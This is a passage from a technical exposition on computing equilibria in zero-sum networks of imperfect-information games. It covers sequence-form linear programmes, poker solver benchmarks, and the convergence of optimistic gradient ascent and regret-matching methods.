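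The optimal $y$ in the second programme is also an equilibrium. For every $x$ in $X$, $y^\top Rx\ge e^\top t=0$. The restricted zero-sum property then gives $x^\top Ry\le0$, so the gap of $y$ is zero. The entries of $t$ measure what each player's neighbours earn from her, which she tries to keep small. In the earlier triangle whose edges are not zero-sum, the three players earn $-5/2$, $2$ and $1/2$ in equilibrium, while their neighbours earn $-1/2$, $-2$ and $5/2$ from them. Both lists sum to zero. If every edge is zero-sum, then $R^\top=-R$, and the two programmes differ only in the sign of the objective.

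In a one-shot game, each treeplex is a simplex, and $w_u$ is a single number that must be at least the payoff of each of $u$'s strategies. Cai and Daskalakis first derived a linear programme from the lawyer game. This programme amounts to the second one above with every plan divided by $n$. Ozan Candogan pointed out to them that it could be rewritten in terms of the players' payoffs, which gives the first programme above.

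The earlier example with players $a$, $b$ and $c$ is small enough to solve by hand. Player $a$ always chooses heads. Let $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be the probabilities that $b$ and $c$ choose heads. The constraints are

$$w_a\ge2\beta-1,\qquad w_b\ge\pm(2-2\gamma),\qquad w_c\ge\pm(1-2\beta),$$

where $\pm$ means that both signs must hold. The smallest possible sum is

$$(2\beta-1)+(2-2\gamma)+|1-2\beta| .$$

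This is zero exactly when $\gamma=1$ and $\beta\le1/2$, which are the equilibria found before.

### Two players

With two players, the programme falls apart into two separate ones. Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' vectors, with constraints $Ex=e$ and $Fy=f$, and let $A$ be the first player's payoff matrix. The dual variables $w_1$ of the first player share constraints only with $y$, and those of the second player only with $x$. One half is

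$$\min\;e^\top w_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad E^\top w_1\ge Ay,\quad Fy=f,\quad y\ge0 .$$

Here the second player chooses the plan that makes the first player's best reply as poor as possible. If we write $p=-w_2$, the other half is

$$\max\;f^\top p\quad\text{subject to}\quad F^\top p\le A^\top x,\quad Ex=e,\quad x\ge0,$$

in which the first player maximises what she can guarantee. These are the two programmes that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel published in 1994, and they are dual to each other. In Kuhn poker, the first one has 13 plan variables and seven dual variables. At its solution, the dual values at the start are $-1/3$ for the Jack, $-1/9$ for the Queen and $7/18$ for the King, and they sum to $-1/18$.

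The same split occurs in any network whose players form two groups with no edges inside either group. Each half determines one group's total payoff, so this total is the same in every equilibrium. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the payoffs of $a$ and $c$ vary but always sum to zero. A triangle has no such split, so its programme has to be solved as a whole.

The first two-player programme also explains the foolish moves described earlier. At an information set that the first player can reach only by a mistake, lowering $w_h$ further doesn't lower $w_\varnothing$, so the second player's plan can be optimal without punishing the mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* gives an example called Guess-the-Ace. The first player can stop, or offer the second \$1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of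 spades. The offer costs her about \$19 on average if he guesses that it is, and about \$981 if he guesses that it isn't. Either way she should stop and get 0, so both guesses give the same optimal value. The game-theory program Gambit solved the linear programme and returned a plan that always guesses the ace.

The remedies described earlier, which give every action at least a small probability, rule this out. A stricter requirement is that worse mistakes be much less likely than milder ones at the same information set. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds an exact equilibrium of this kind in polynomial time.

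### How large the programme is

The network programme has one plan variable and one inequality for each sequence of each player. It also has one dual variable and one equation for each information set and for each player's empty sequence. Its nonzero coefficients are the nonzero entries of $R$, which appear once, and those of $E$, which appear twice.

For the ring of three Kuhn poker games this gives:

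| | Sequence form | Pure plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plan variables | 75 | 12,288 |
| Dual variables | 39 | 3 |
| Equations | 39 | 3 |
| Inequalities | 75 | 12,288 |
| Payoff coefficients | 180 | about 100 million |

If each player had a separate empty sequence for each of her two games, the sequence-form counts would be 78 and 42 instead of 75 and 39. The two copies of $E$ add 222 coefficients to the 180 payoffs, so only 402 of the 12,996 entries in the constraint matrix are nonzero. At the optimum, the three players' terms in the objective are their equilibrium payoffs, $2/18$, $-1/18$ and $-1/18$. Each additional player in the ring adds 25 plan variables and 13 dual variables.

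The pairwise structure keeps the equilibrium conditions linear. If three people play Kuhn poker for a single pot, the probability of an outcome can contain a product of two opponents' variables, and the conditions are no longer linear. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) solves a simplified version of that game using a model with 249 variables and 198 quadratic constraints. The commercial solver Gurobi took 9.7 seconds, which is a long time for a model of this size.

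### What follows from the programme

Solving a linear programme takes time polynomial in its size, so finding an equilibrium of the network takes time polynomial in the size of the trees' description. If the payoffs and chance probabilities are rational, some equilibrium has rational weights, and the solver can find it exactly.

The programme also describes the convex set of equilibria by linear constraints, so one can search it for particular equilibria. At an optimal solution, $e_u^\top w_u$ equals player $u$'s equilibrium payoff, because each term is at least that player's payoff, and the terms and the payoffs both sum to zero. To find the range of one player's equilibrium payoffs, one can add the constraint $\sum_ue_u^\top w_u=0$ and then maximise and minimise $e_u^\top w_u$ for that player. In the example, player $c$'s equilibrium payoff ranges from 0 to 1.

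The earlier result on coarse correlated equilibria also holds on trees, both exactly and approximately. Suppose a mediator draws the players' sequence-form vectors $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ from a joint distribution, and each player $u$ could gain at most $\varepsilon_u$ by committing to a fixed plan before the draw. As in one-shot networks, her payoff from a fixed plan depends only on her neighbours' averages, so her best reply to $\bar x=\mathbb E[x]$ earns at most $\mathbb E[U_u(x)]+\varepsilon_u$. Summing these bounds over all players shows that the gap of $\bar x$ is at most $\sum_u\varepsilon_u$. In an exact coarse correlated equilibrium every $\varepsilon_u$ is 0, so $\bar x$ is a Nash equilibrium.

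### What solvers can handle

In the 2000s, linear programming was the main tool for solving large poker games. Miltersen and Sørensen report that Billings and colleagues applied the programme to simplified versions of Texas hold'em with about ten million positions each. They also report that Gilpin and Sandholm used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a smaller game in which each player gets one private card.

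Memory became a problem in larger games, because a standard solver needs the whole payoff matrix, which can have one nonzero entry for each leaf. Kuhn poker with 1,326 ranked cards, as many as there are two-card hands in Texas hold'em, has only 5,305 sequences per player. But its matrix has almost 8.8 million nonzero entries, because each card can be dealt against every other card. Researchers therefore turned to counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which records at each information set how much better each action would have done so far and favours the actions with the best record. The average of its plans approaches an equilibrium. CFR can calculate payoffs from the rules as it runs, so it needs to store only a few numbers per sequence.

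*Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) made linear programming competitive again by compressing the payoff matrix $A$ into the form $\hat A+UV^\top$, where $\hat A$, $U$ and $V$ together have far fewer nonzero entries than $A$. The linear program uses these three matrices in place of $A$, with extra variables for $U^\top x$.

Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, found a more effective compression for poker. The matrix of wins and losses for 1,326 ranked cards has about 1.76 million nonzero entries. When the rows and columns are sorted by strength, each row differs from the one before it in only two places. Storing the differences takes fewer than 7,000 numbers, including those needed to add them up again. This adds variables to the linear programme for running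 totals of the weights, each defined from the previous one.

Compression helps little if the matrix is large because the game has many information sets. *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) studies games in which a random subset of each player's actions is available. Every subset is a separate information set. With 11 actions, a player has 2,047 information sets and 11,265 sequences, and the programme has 13,313 variables. With 12 actions, it would have 28,673 variables.

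The table shows how long Gurobi took to solve linear programmes for several two-player games. The times leave out the compression itself.

| Game | Nonzero entries | After compression | Solving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13-card version | 95,056 | 31,522 | 0.24 seconds | Zhang and Sandholm |
| Small version of Battleship | 3.3 million | no gain | 20 seconds | Zhang and Sandholm |
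| Hold'em, last betting round | 59 million | 0.74 million | 6 minutes | Zhang and Sandholm |
| Hold'em, last betting round, more bet sizes | 479 million | 1.65 million | 2 hours 34 minutes | Farina and Sandholm |
| Random subsets of 11 actions | 127 million | not tried | 293 seconds | *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* |

The entries are those of the payoff matrix for the first four games and those of the full constraint matrix for the last.

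A general-purpose version of CFR needed about half an hour on the Leduc game and an estimated 15 hours on the Battleship game to bring the gap down to 0.0001 of the largest payoff. In the hold'em game with 59 million entries, compression took 145 seconds and cut the solver's time from 48 minutes to 6 and its memory from 5.6 gigabytes to 0.26. A version of CFR written specially for poker, given the same total time, was about 3,000 times further from equilibrium.

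A linear programme can also include extra conditions. Farina and Sandholm required every weight to be 0 or 1, which turns the problem into an integer programme that finds the best plan without randomness. In eight endgames from a match between professionals and the poker program Libratus, such plans secured at least 98.26% of the value of the game. For four of the eight, they had to use a smaller set of bet sizes. So in these endgames a player hardly needs to randomise her bluffs, because the cards she holds already make her unpredictable.

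### When memory favours iterative methods

A solver has to store more than the payoff matrix. Gurobi used up all 32 gigabytes of memory on Farina and Sandholm's computer trying to solve an uncompressed endgame with 96 million nonzero entries, although the entries alone take up little more than one gigabyte. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, while interior-point methods pass through its middle. Both solve systems of equations at every step by factorising a matrix, and the factors can have many more nonzero entries than the original.

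First-order methods avoid this because they only multiply the payoff matrix by a plan, and they can compute each entry as needed. The software released with *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) does this for its five test games instead of storing their payoff matrices. It finds best replies by a backward pass whose time and memory grow in proportion to the number of information sets.

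Solvers for general linear programmes also use the same idea. PDLP, described in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), uses only multiplications by the constraint matrix, which run well on graphics processors. It must store the matrix, but not its factors. *D-PDLP* (2026) spreads the work over several processors.

CFR can be slow to reach high accuracy. It is guaranteed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so ten times the accuracy can take a hundred times as long. Other first-order methods have had a guarantee of $1/\varepsilon$ since the early 2000s, but CFR is usually faster in practice. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) presents a variant of CFR's update rule that achieves the $1/\varepsilon$ guarantee in zero-sum matrix games.

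An approximate solution is often enough. Farina and Sandholm note that a poker plan is generally good enough to face top professionals if a perfect opponent could win no more than 0.1% to 1% of the pot from it. Their version of CFR, running on a laptop's graphics processor with the compressed matrix, found such plans within six seconds for endgames that took Gurobi up to several hours to solve exactly.

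An iterative method is therefore better if the payoff matrix doesn't fit in memory and doesn't compress, or if an approximate equilibrium is enough. Linear programming is better for exact values, for refinements that need an exact corner of the polytope, and for plans with extra constraints. In a network, the programme must also hold every edge's payoff matrix at once. An iterative method can compute $Rx$ one edge at a time, and each player needs only her own payoffs and her neighbours' current plans.

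## How do players who learn by optimistic gradient ascent reach the equilibrium?

The players of a zero-sum network can also reach an equilibrium without a linear programme or other central solver, by playing repeatedly while each adjusts her plan to the payoffs she has seen. Piliouras and colleagues proved this for optimistic gradient ascent. After $T$ rounds, the players' plans, averaged over those rounds, are within a constant times $1/T$ of an equilibrium. Their current plans also converge, but the speed depends on the game and can be very low.

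### Regret

Let $x^t$ be the joint vector of everyone's plans in round $t$. After the round, player $u$ sees the vector $\sum_v A^{uv}x_v^t$, which she needs to work out how any plan would have done against her neighbours. Her regret is how much more she would have earned with the best single plan, chosen in hindsight, than with the plans she used:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_u(T)=\max_{x_u\in X_u}\sum_{t=1}^T x_u^\top\sum_vA^{uv}x_v^t\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^T U_u(x^t).$$

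A learning algorithm has no regret if $\mathrm{Reg}_u(T)/T$ tends to zero whatever the other players do. Many simple algorithms keep regret within a constant multiple of $\sqrt T$, and no algorithm can guarantee slower growth against arbitrary opponents.

Cai and Daskalakis proved that if each of $n$ players in a one-shot zero-sum network has regret at most $g(T)$, their average plans form an $n\,g(T)/T$-equilibrium. On trees, this follows from the earlier argument about a mediator. If the mediator picks one of the $T$ rounds at random, player $u$ could gain $\mathrm{Reg}_u(T)/T$ by committing to a fixed plan instead. The gap of the average $\bar x$ of $x^1,\dots,x^T$ is the sum of these gains:

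$$\operatorname{gap}(\bar x)=\frac1T\sum_u\mathrm{Reg}_u(T).$$

No single player can gain more than the gap by deviating. For example, if five players each have a regret of 10 after 1,000 rounds, no player can gain more than 0.05 against the average plans.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had already shown that the players' average strategies converge when every edge is zero-sum, but their proof relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Cai and Daskalakis's proof only requires adding up payoffs.

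When regret is of order $\sqrt T$, the gap falls like $1/\sqrt T$. For the gap to fall like $1/T$, the players' total regret must stay below a fixed bound for all $T$. No method can guarantee this against arbitrary opponents, but it is possible when all the players use a method that makes them predictable to each other.

### From gradient ascent to optimistic gradient ascent

In plain gradient ascent, a player multiplies her payoff vector by a small step size $\eta$, adds the result to her plan, and then moves to the nearest point of her treeplex.

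On a treeplex, this method avoids the problem described earlier for behavioural probabilities, where a first player who always bet with the King, and had an unused instruction to fold after checking, could not improve by small changes. In sequence form, her weights for check, bet, check-fold and check-call are $(0,1,0,0)$, and the payoff vector against the same bad opponent is $(0,\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. A step with $\eta=0.9$ gives $(0,\,1.3,\,-0.3,\,0.6)$, and the nearest valid plan is $(0.1,\,0.9,\,0,\,0.1)$. She now checks a tenth of the time and always calls afterwards, which improves her expected payoff.

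Trouble starts when the opponent learns too. In matching pennies, let $u$ win 1 if the choices match and lose 1 otherwise, and let the two players choose heads with probabilities $\tfrac12+a$ and $\tfrac12+b$. A round of plain gradient ascent adds $2\eta b$ to $a$ and subtracts $2\eta a$ from $b$. The plans circle around the equilibrium $a=b=0$, and

$$a^2+b^2\quad\text{grows by the factor}\quad1+4\eta^2$$

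in every round until a probability reaches 0 or 1. The averages can still converge, but the players' current plans do not.

Optimistic gradient ascent adds a prediction. Each player keeps a private reference plan $\hat x_u^t$ besides the plan $x_u^t$ that she plays, and updates them by

$$x_u^t=\operatorname*{argmax}_{x\in X_u}\Bigl\{\eta\,x^\top\sum_vA^{uv}x_v^{t-1}-\tfrac12\|x-\hat x_u^t\|^2\Bigr\},$$

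$$\hat x_u^{t+1}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{x\in X_u}\Bigl\{\eta\,x^\top\sum_vA^{uv}x_v^{t}-\tfrac12\|x-\hat x_u^t\|^2\Bigr\}.$$

Each line is a gradient step from the reference plan. In the first, the player assumes that the last round's payoffs will recur and plays the resulting plan. In the second, she updates the reference plan with the payoffs that actually occurred.

As long as no probability reaches 0 or 1, the two lines combine into a single rule. If $g^t$ is her payoff vector in round $t$, her plan moves by $\eta(2g^t-g^{t-1})$, so she extrapolates the latest trend. In matching pennies with $\eta<1/4$, this eventually multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium in each round by

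$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-16\eta^2}}2\;\approx\;1-4\eta^2 .$$

The prediction turns an outward spiral into an inward one of about the same speed. At $\eta=1/16$, the squared distance to the equilibrium doubles every 45 rounds under plain gradient ascent and halves every 43 rounds under the optimistic version.

### One update for the whole network

The players' separate updates are together a single update on the joint polytope:

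$$x^t=\operatorname*{argmax}_{x\in X}\Bigl\{\eta\,x^\top Rx^{t-1}-\tfrac12\|x-\hat x^t\|^2\Bigr\},\qquad \hat x^{t+1}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{x\in X}\Bigl\{\eta\,x^\top Rx^{t}-\tfrac12\|x-\hat x^t\|^2\Bigr\}.$$

Each term in the braces is a sum with one part per player, and no constraint of $X$ links different players. So we can maximize over $X$ by maximizing separately over each of $X_1,\dots,X_n$. The network of learners therefore behaves like one representative learning against an exact copy of herself, although no player needs to know $R$.

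Replacing $R$ with the skew-symmetric matrix $K=\tfrac12(R-R^\top)$ leaves the updates unchanged, since both matrices give the same payoffs on $X$. The network's updates are therefore identical to those of two players in an ordinary zero-sum game with payoff $x^\top Ky$ who both start from the same point of $X$. Convergence theorems for optimistic gradient ascent in two-player zero-sum games on polytopes thus also apply to networks. Piliouras and colleagues instead adapt the two-player proofs to $R$, using the restricted zero-sum property wherever the originals use skew symmetry.

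### Why the averages converge at rate 1/T

Write $g^t=Rx^t$ for the joint payoff vector. For every $x$ in $X$, the two projections in round $t$ give

$$\begin{aligned}2\eta\,(x-x^t)^\top g^t\;\le\;&\|\hat x^t-x\|^2-\|\hat x^{t+1}-x\|^2\\&-\|x^t-\hat x^t\|^2-\|\hat x^{t+1}-x^t\|^2+2\eta^2\|g^t-g^{t-1}\|^2 .\end{aligned}$$

The left side is $2\eta$ times this round's regret compared with $x$. On the right, the first line telescopes when we sum over the rounds. The next two terms reduce the bound by the squared distances the plans moved, and the last term is the amount that wrong predictions add to it.

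Predictions are wrong only to the extent that plans change. Let $\|R\|$ be the largest factor by which $R$ can lengthen a vector. Then

$$\|g^t-g^{t-1}\|^2\le\|R\|^2\|x^t-x^{t-1}\|^2\le2\|R\|^2\bigl(\|x^t-\hat x^t\|^2+\|\hat x^t-x^{t-1}\|^2\bigr).$$

If $\eta\le1/(2\|R\|)$, the cost of wrong predictions in round $t$ is at most $\|x^t-\hat x^t\|^2+\|\hat x^t-x^{t-1}\|^2$. The bound already subtracts the first of these in round $t$ and the second in round $t-1$. In the first round the second term is zero if $\hat x^1=x^0$. So the costs cancel, and with $D$ for the largest distance between two points of $X$,

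$$2\eta\sum_{t=1}^T(x-x^t)^\top Rx^t\;\le\;\|\hat x^1-x\|^2\;\le\;D^2 .$$

The total regret therefore never exceeds $D^2/(2\eta)$, however long the players continue. Since $(x^t)^\top Rx^t=0$, the left side is just $2\eta T\,x^\top R\bar x$. Taking the maximum over $x$ gives

$$\operatorname{gap}(\bar x)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta T},$$

which is $D^2\|R\|/T$ at the largest step size allowed. In two-player matching pennies, $\|R\|=2$ and $D^2=4$, so the gap after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.008.

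Piliouras and colleagues state the theorem for $\eta\le\min\{1/(8\|R\|^2),1\}$. Under this condition, their argument gives $128/T$ for matching pennies instead of $8/T$. The limit on $\eta$ should be proportional to $1/\|R\|$ rather than $1/\|R\|^2$, because multiplying all payoffs by ten and dividing $\eta$ by ten leaves every plan in every round the same. Their condition is therefore needlessly strict when $\|R\|$ is large.

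### Why the current plans converge

Let $X^*$ be the set of equilibria, and apply the inequality for round $t$ with $x$ equal to $x^*$, the equilibrium nearest to $\hat x^t$. By the restricted zero-sum property,

$$(x^*-x^t)^\top Rx^t=x^{*\top}Rx^t=-(x^t)^\top Rx^*\ge0,$$

because no plan earns more than 0 against an equilibrium. The left side of the inequality is therefore never negative. If $\eta\le1/(8\|R\|)$, rearranging gives

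$$\Theta^{t+1}\le\Theta^t-\tfrac{15}{16}\bigl(\|\hat x^{t+1}-x^t\|^2+\|x^t-\hat x^t\|^2\bigr),$$

where $\Theta^t=\operatorname{dist}^2(\hat x^t,X^*)+\tfrac1{16}\|\hat x^t-x^{t-1}\|^2$ is the squared distance from equilibrium plus a small correction. So $\Theta^t$ never increases, and it falls by more when the plans move further.

The players might still slow to a crawl far from any equilibrium. Metric subregularity rules this out. It requires a constant $C>0$ such that, for every $x$ in $X$ outside $X^*$,

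$$\max_{x'\in X,\;x'\ne x}\frac{(x'-x)^\top Rx}{\|x'-x\|}\;\ge\;C\operatorname{dist}(x,X^*).$$

The left side is the highest rate at which a representative could improve on $x$ against an opponent who uses $x$. The condition therefore ensures that a representative has a strong incentive to change its plans whenever they are far from equilibrium.

Every zero-sum network of tree games has such a constant because its polytope has finitely many corners. The gap of $x$ is the maximum of $v^\top Rx$ over the corners $v$, so its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces. The gap is zero on $X^*$, and because there are finitely many pieces, it rises away from $X^*$ with at least some positive slope. The slope of a curved function such as the squared distance to $X^*$ would shrink to zero near $X^*$.

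With a strong incentive to move, a gradient step covers a distance of at least a fixed multiple of $\eta C\operatorname{dist}(\hat x^{t+1},X^*)$. Each round thus removes at least a fixed fraction of $\Theta^t$, and Piliouras and colleagues arrive at

$$\operatorname{dist}^2(x^t,X^*)\le64\operatorname{dist}^2(x^1,X^*)\,(1+C_2)^{-t},\qquad C_2=\min\left\{\frac{16\eta^2C^2}{81},\,\frac12\right\}.$$

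(Their steps as written give only 15/16 of this $C_2$ and measure the initial distance at $\hat x^1$ instead of $x^1$. Neither error matters much.) The distances between successive plans also shrink geometrically, so the players converge to a single equilibrium, which depends on where they start.

### How slow the convergence can be

The constant $C$ can be small, and $C_2$ contains its square. With $\eta=0.01$ and $C=0.1$, $C_2$ is about $2\times10^{-7}$, and the bound takes about 3.5 million rounds to halve. Because of the factor 64, the bound falls below the initial squared distance only after six halvings, or about 21 million rounds.

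Convergence can be faster than the bound. For matching pennies, the best constant is $C=\sqrt2$. At $\eta=1/16$, the bound then halves every 450 rounds, while the squared distance itself halves every 43.

Convergence can actually be slow, however. Suppose two pairs of players play matching pennies with the same step size, one pair at stake 1 and the other at stake 0.01. The larger stake limits the step to $\eta=1/16$, and the second pair then needs about 440,000 rounds to halve its squared distance to equilibrium. Mistakes at such a low stake lose little, so the second pair's gap is small long before its plans are accurate.

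Learning can be slower in larger networks even if all the stakes are equal. For example, $n$ players in a ring might each play matching pennies with both neighbours, winning from the next player if their choices match and losing to the previous one if theirs match. Each player's best choice depends on the difference between her two neighbours' probabilities of heads. In a large ring, these probabilities can vary so gradually from player to player that this difference is tiny everywhere, which gives every player little incentive to change her own. The table gives the number of rounds the slowest such pattern takes to halve its squared distance from equilibrium, at the largest step size that the convergence proof allows.

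| Players in the ring | Rounds to halve the squared distance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 43 |
| 20 | about 460 |
| 100 | about 11,250 |

For large rings, the time grows with the square of the number of players.

### The 2022 experiments

Piliouras and colleagues tested the method on several small networks and searched for the best step size in each. They tested the averages on matching pennies with 20 players, a random four-player network, and Kuhn poker with five players. They tested the current plans on random networks of three and four players and the same kind of Kuhn network. Each Kuhn player took part in exactly two games to keep the running time down.

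Both the averages and the current plans converged in all these tests. On a logarithmic scale, the distance of the current plans from equilibrium fell quickly, as the theorem predicts. But the four-player random network took much longer than the three-player one, and the five-player Kuhn network took longer still. When each player played matching pennies against two opponents, convergence was far slower with 20 players than with four, as the calculation for the ring suggests.

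These are limited tests of a theorem about trees. Each random game was a 3 by 3 matrix in sequence form, so each player had three sequences, one of them empty. That leaves each player a single choice between two actions, so the random games have essentially no tree structure. Only the Kuhn poker experiment tested the method on plans with several decisions.

The researchers also found it difficult to simulate larger games in which several players each play more than one opponent, such as Leduc poker, which has a payoff matrix of dimension 337. Slow convergence and the search for a step size are more likely causes than the size of the game. A ring of five Leduc players would have about 3,400 plan variables, and Gurobi solved a larger linear programme, the one for random action sets with 13,313 variables, in under five minutes.

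### Rival iterative methods

The regret theorem does not depend on the learning algorithm, so the players of a network could also use CFR. At each information set, CFR usually uses regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets and needs no step size or projection onto the treeplex. In two-player games, CFR usually beats gradient methods in practice despite its weaker guarantee.

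*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* explains much of this puzzle. In regret matching, the length of the regret vector acts as the inverse of a step size. This helps by adapting the step size to the game, but in predictive regret matching plus, the fastest variant, the vector can get shorter. The steps then grow, and the player becomes harder for her opponent to predict. In one 3 by 3 game, this appears to slow the convergence of the averages to a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The paper corrects the flaw by never letting the vector shrink. It also gives optimistic gradient descent a step size that adapts to past prediction errors, and this version performed about as well as the best regret-matching methods on most of the test games. The weak results of gradient methods in practice may therefore be due more to fixed step sizes than to the gradient steps themselves.

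The paper also proves that CFR has constant regret on two-player trees and that the best plan it has found so far approaches equilibrium at rate $1/\sqrt T$. Both results assume an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because a player with the Jack never calls.

A step of optimistic gradient ascent is also fairly slow to compute on a tree. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that finding the nearest point of a treeplex with $m$ variables takes time proportional to $m\log^2m$, and that few people do this in practice. Most gradient methods for trees instead measure distance simplex by simplex, as Hoda and colleagues did, so they can compute an update in a single pass.

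A block-coordinate method divides a player's decision points into blocks and updates the blocks in turn from the bottom of the tree, so later blocks can use the results of earlier ones. In two-player games, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium at rate $1/T$, and the bound does not get worse with more blocks. In experiments, the method usually outperformed mirror prox, a standard gradient method, and occasionally outperformed CFR⁺, a fast version of CFR.

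Restarting helped more. Whenever the gap falls to a set fraction of its value at the last restart, the algorithm starts again from its current solution, so the average no longer includes the poor early plans. The theory behind restarting uses the same minimum slope of the gap as the proof for current plans. The restarted block method overtook CFR⁺ on some games, and CFR⁺ itself converged geometrically on one game when restarted. The researchers excluded methods that rely on current plans from the comparison, because the geometric phase of those methods often begins only after very many rounds.

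Players can also avoid projections by using best replies, which need only a backward pass through the tree. *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer, 2023) approximates each optimistic step with a number of best replies that grows only logarithmically with the round. After $N$ best replies, the gap of the averages in a two-player zero-sum game is of order $\log N/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for earlier methods of this kind. The current plans again converge geometrically, at a speed that depends on a constant of the game that is generally hard to evaluate.

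### Rates without a game-dependent constant

A bound containing $C$ gives a usable number of rounds only if $C$ can be estimated. For some methods, such a constant is unavoidable. The averages of optimistic multiplicative weights, which updates probabilities by multiplication instead of addition, converge at rate $1/T$. But Cai and colleagues (2025) report a proof that its current plans can take arbitrarily long to converge in a suitably chosen game.

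Optimistic gradient ascent does better in this respect. Its current plans have a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ in two-player zero-sum games, with no constant like $C$, and this rate is tight. By the argument with $K$, the same holds for networks of tree games. Accelerated versions achieve order $1/T$, the best possible rate for methods that use only payoff vectors.

The 2025 paper also contains a remarkably simple way to get $1/T$. Each player runs her learning algorithm privately, but in round $t$ she plays the average of its first $t$ plans. The algorithm needs to know how its plans would have done against the other players' private plans, which nobody played. If everyone uses the same scheme, she can work this out, because payoffs are linear. Let $\bar u^t$ be the payoff vector she sees against the other players' averages, and $u^k$ the hidden vector for round $k$. Then

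$$u^t=t\,\bar u^t-\sum_{k<t}u^k .$$

For example, if an action earns 5 in round 3 and its first two hidden payoffs were 4 and 2, its third hidden payoff is $3\times5-4-2=9$. The player passes the hidden payoffs to her private algorithm, which therefore runs exactly as if everyone were playing their private plans.

The players' current plans are now averages, so any convergence rate for averages also applies to them. For one-shot zero-sum networks, Cai and colleagues combine the scheme with optimistic multiplicative weights. For a fixed number of players, the error is of order $\log d/T$, where $d$ is the largest number of actions any player has.

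They state their rates only for one-shot games, but the scheme requires only convex sets of plans and linear payoffs, and treeplexes and network payoffs meet these requirements. When players in a network of tree games combine the scheme with optimistic gradient ascent, their current plans therefore have a gap of at most $D^2/(2\eta t)$ in every round $t$.

The scheme adds nothing for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium, since they could return the average. It matters when the players actually play the rounds and care about their payoff in each one. It also requires every player to cooperate, because the calculation of hidden payoffs fails if a neighbour does not play averages. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player track her regret and, if it grows too large, switch to a standard no-regret algorithm.

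The table compares the rates for current plans. Rates without a constant like $C$ may still depend on the size of the game and of its payoffs.

| Method | Games | Rate for current plans | Constant like $C$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient ascent | Networks of tree games | Geometric | Yes |
| Optimistic gradient ascent | Networks of tree games | $1/\sqrt T$ | No |
| Playing averages, with optimistic gradient ascent | Networks of tree games | $1/T$ | No |
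| Playing averages, with optimistic multiplicative weights | One-shot networks | $\log d/T$ | No |

In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) proved that the current plans also converge at a geometric rate in one version of regret matching, which has no step size to tune and needs one payoff vector per round. The length of its regret vector converges to a finite limit, which determines the effective step size. Near equilibrium, the plans then follow the same kind of recursion as optimistic gradient ascent. They converge if the step size times the largest singular value of the relevant payoff matrix is below $1/\sqrt3$, and their distance from equilibrium can shrink by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$ per round. If the players take turns to update, the bound on this product rises to 2/3 and small steps make about twice as much progress.

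In 240 random games, the measured speeds matched these formulas, and the method typically reached 72% of the speed of hand-tuned optimistic gradient steps. But the speed still depends on the game. The proof covers only two-player matrix games and does not yet extend to CFR on a tree.

All these rates assume that a player sees how every action would have done. If she sees only the payoff of the action she took, current plans converge more slowly. Cai and colleagues have each player hold her plan fixed for long stretches while she estimates the missing payoffs, and obtain a rate of about $T^{-1/5}$ in one-shot zero-sum networks. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that no method in which players learn independently can guarantee better than $T^{-1/4}$ for the root-mean-square error, even in two-player matrix games, although averages can reach $T^{-1/2}$. When her opponent is close to equilibrium,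 a player's actions are almost equally good, so she needs many rounds to tell which is better. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) extends learning from this limited feedback to tree games, where players estimate the missing payoffs using their sequence-form weights.

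## Where does the reduction stop working?

Each assumption behind the reduction supports a different step, so if one fails, the steps that don't depend on it still work. With perfect recall, a player's plans are the solutions of a few linear equations. With pairwise payoffs, a single matrix $R$ can hold all the payoffs. The zero-sum condition makes $x^\top Rx$ zero on the joint polytope, so a linear programme can find the equilibrium.

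### A player who forgets

Without perfect recall, several of a player's own sequences can lead to the same information set, and her weights then have to satisfy quadratic equations. Koller and Megiddo showed that it is hard to compute what such a player can guarantee against an opponent. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen proved in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that the problem is NP-hard even without an opponent or chance moves.

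In their smallest example, the player turns left or right three times, and all her decision points belong to one information set. She can't tell how many turns she has already made, so she must use the same probability $p$ of turning left each time. Three lefts pay −2, three rights pay −1, and everything else pays 0. Her expected payoff is

$$-2p^3-(1-p)^3,$$

which is largest at $p=\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$, where she loses about 0.34. As in Koller and Megiddo's two-player example, the best probability is irrational. Mixing pure plans doesn't help her, since each of them earns −2 or −1.

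The hardness proof uses the same kind of forgetting to test a logical formula. The formula has $m=2^k$ clauses, and each clause holds if at least one of its three variables has the right truth value. The player first makes $2k$ turns within a single information set. Each pair of turns gives a binary digit, 0 for left-right and 1 for right-left. If both turns in a pair are the same, the game ends with payoff 0. The $k$ digits determine a clause, and the player then chooses truth values for its variables without knowing which clause it is. She wins 1 if the clause holds.

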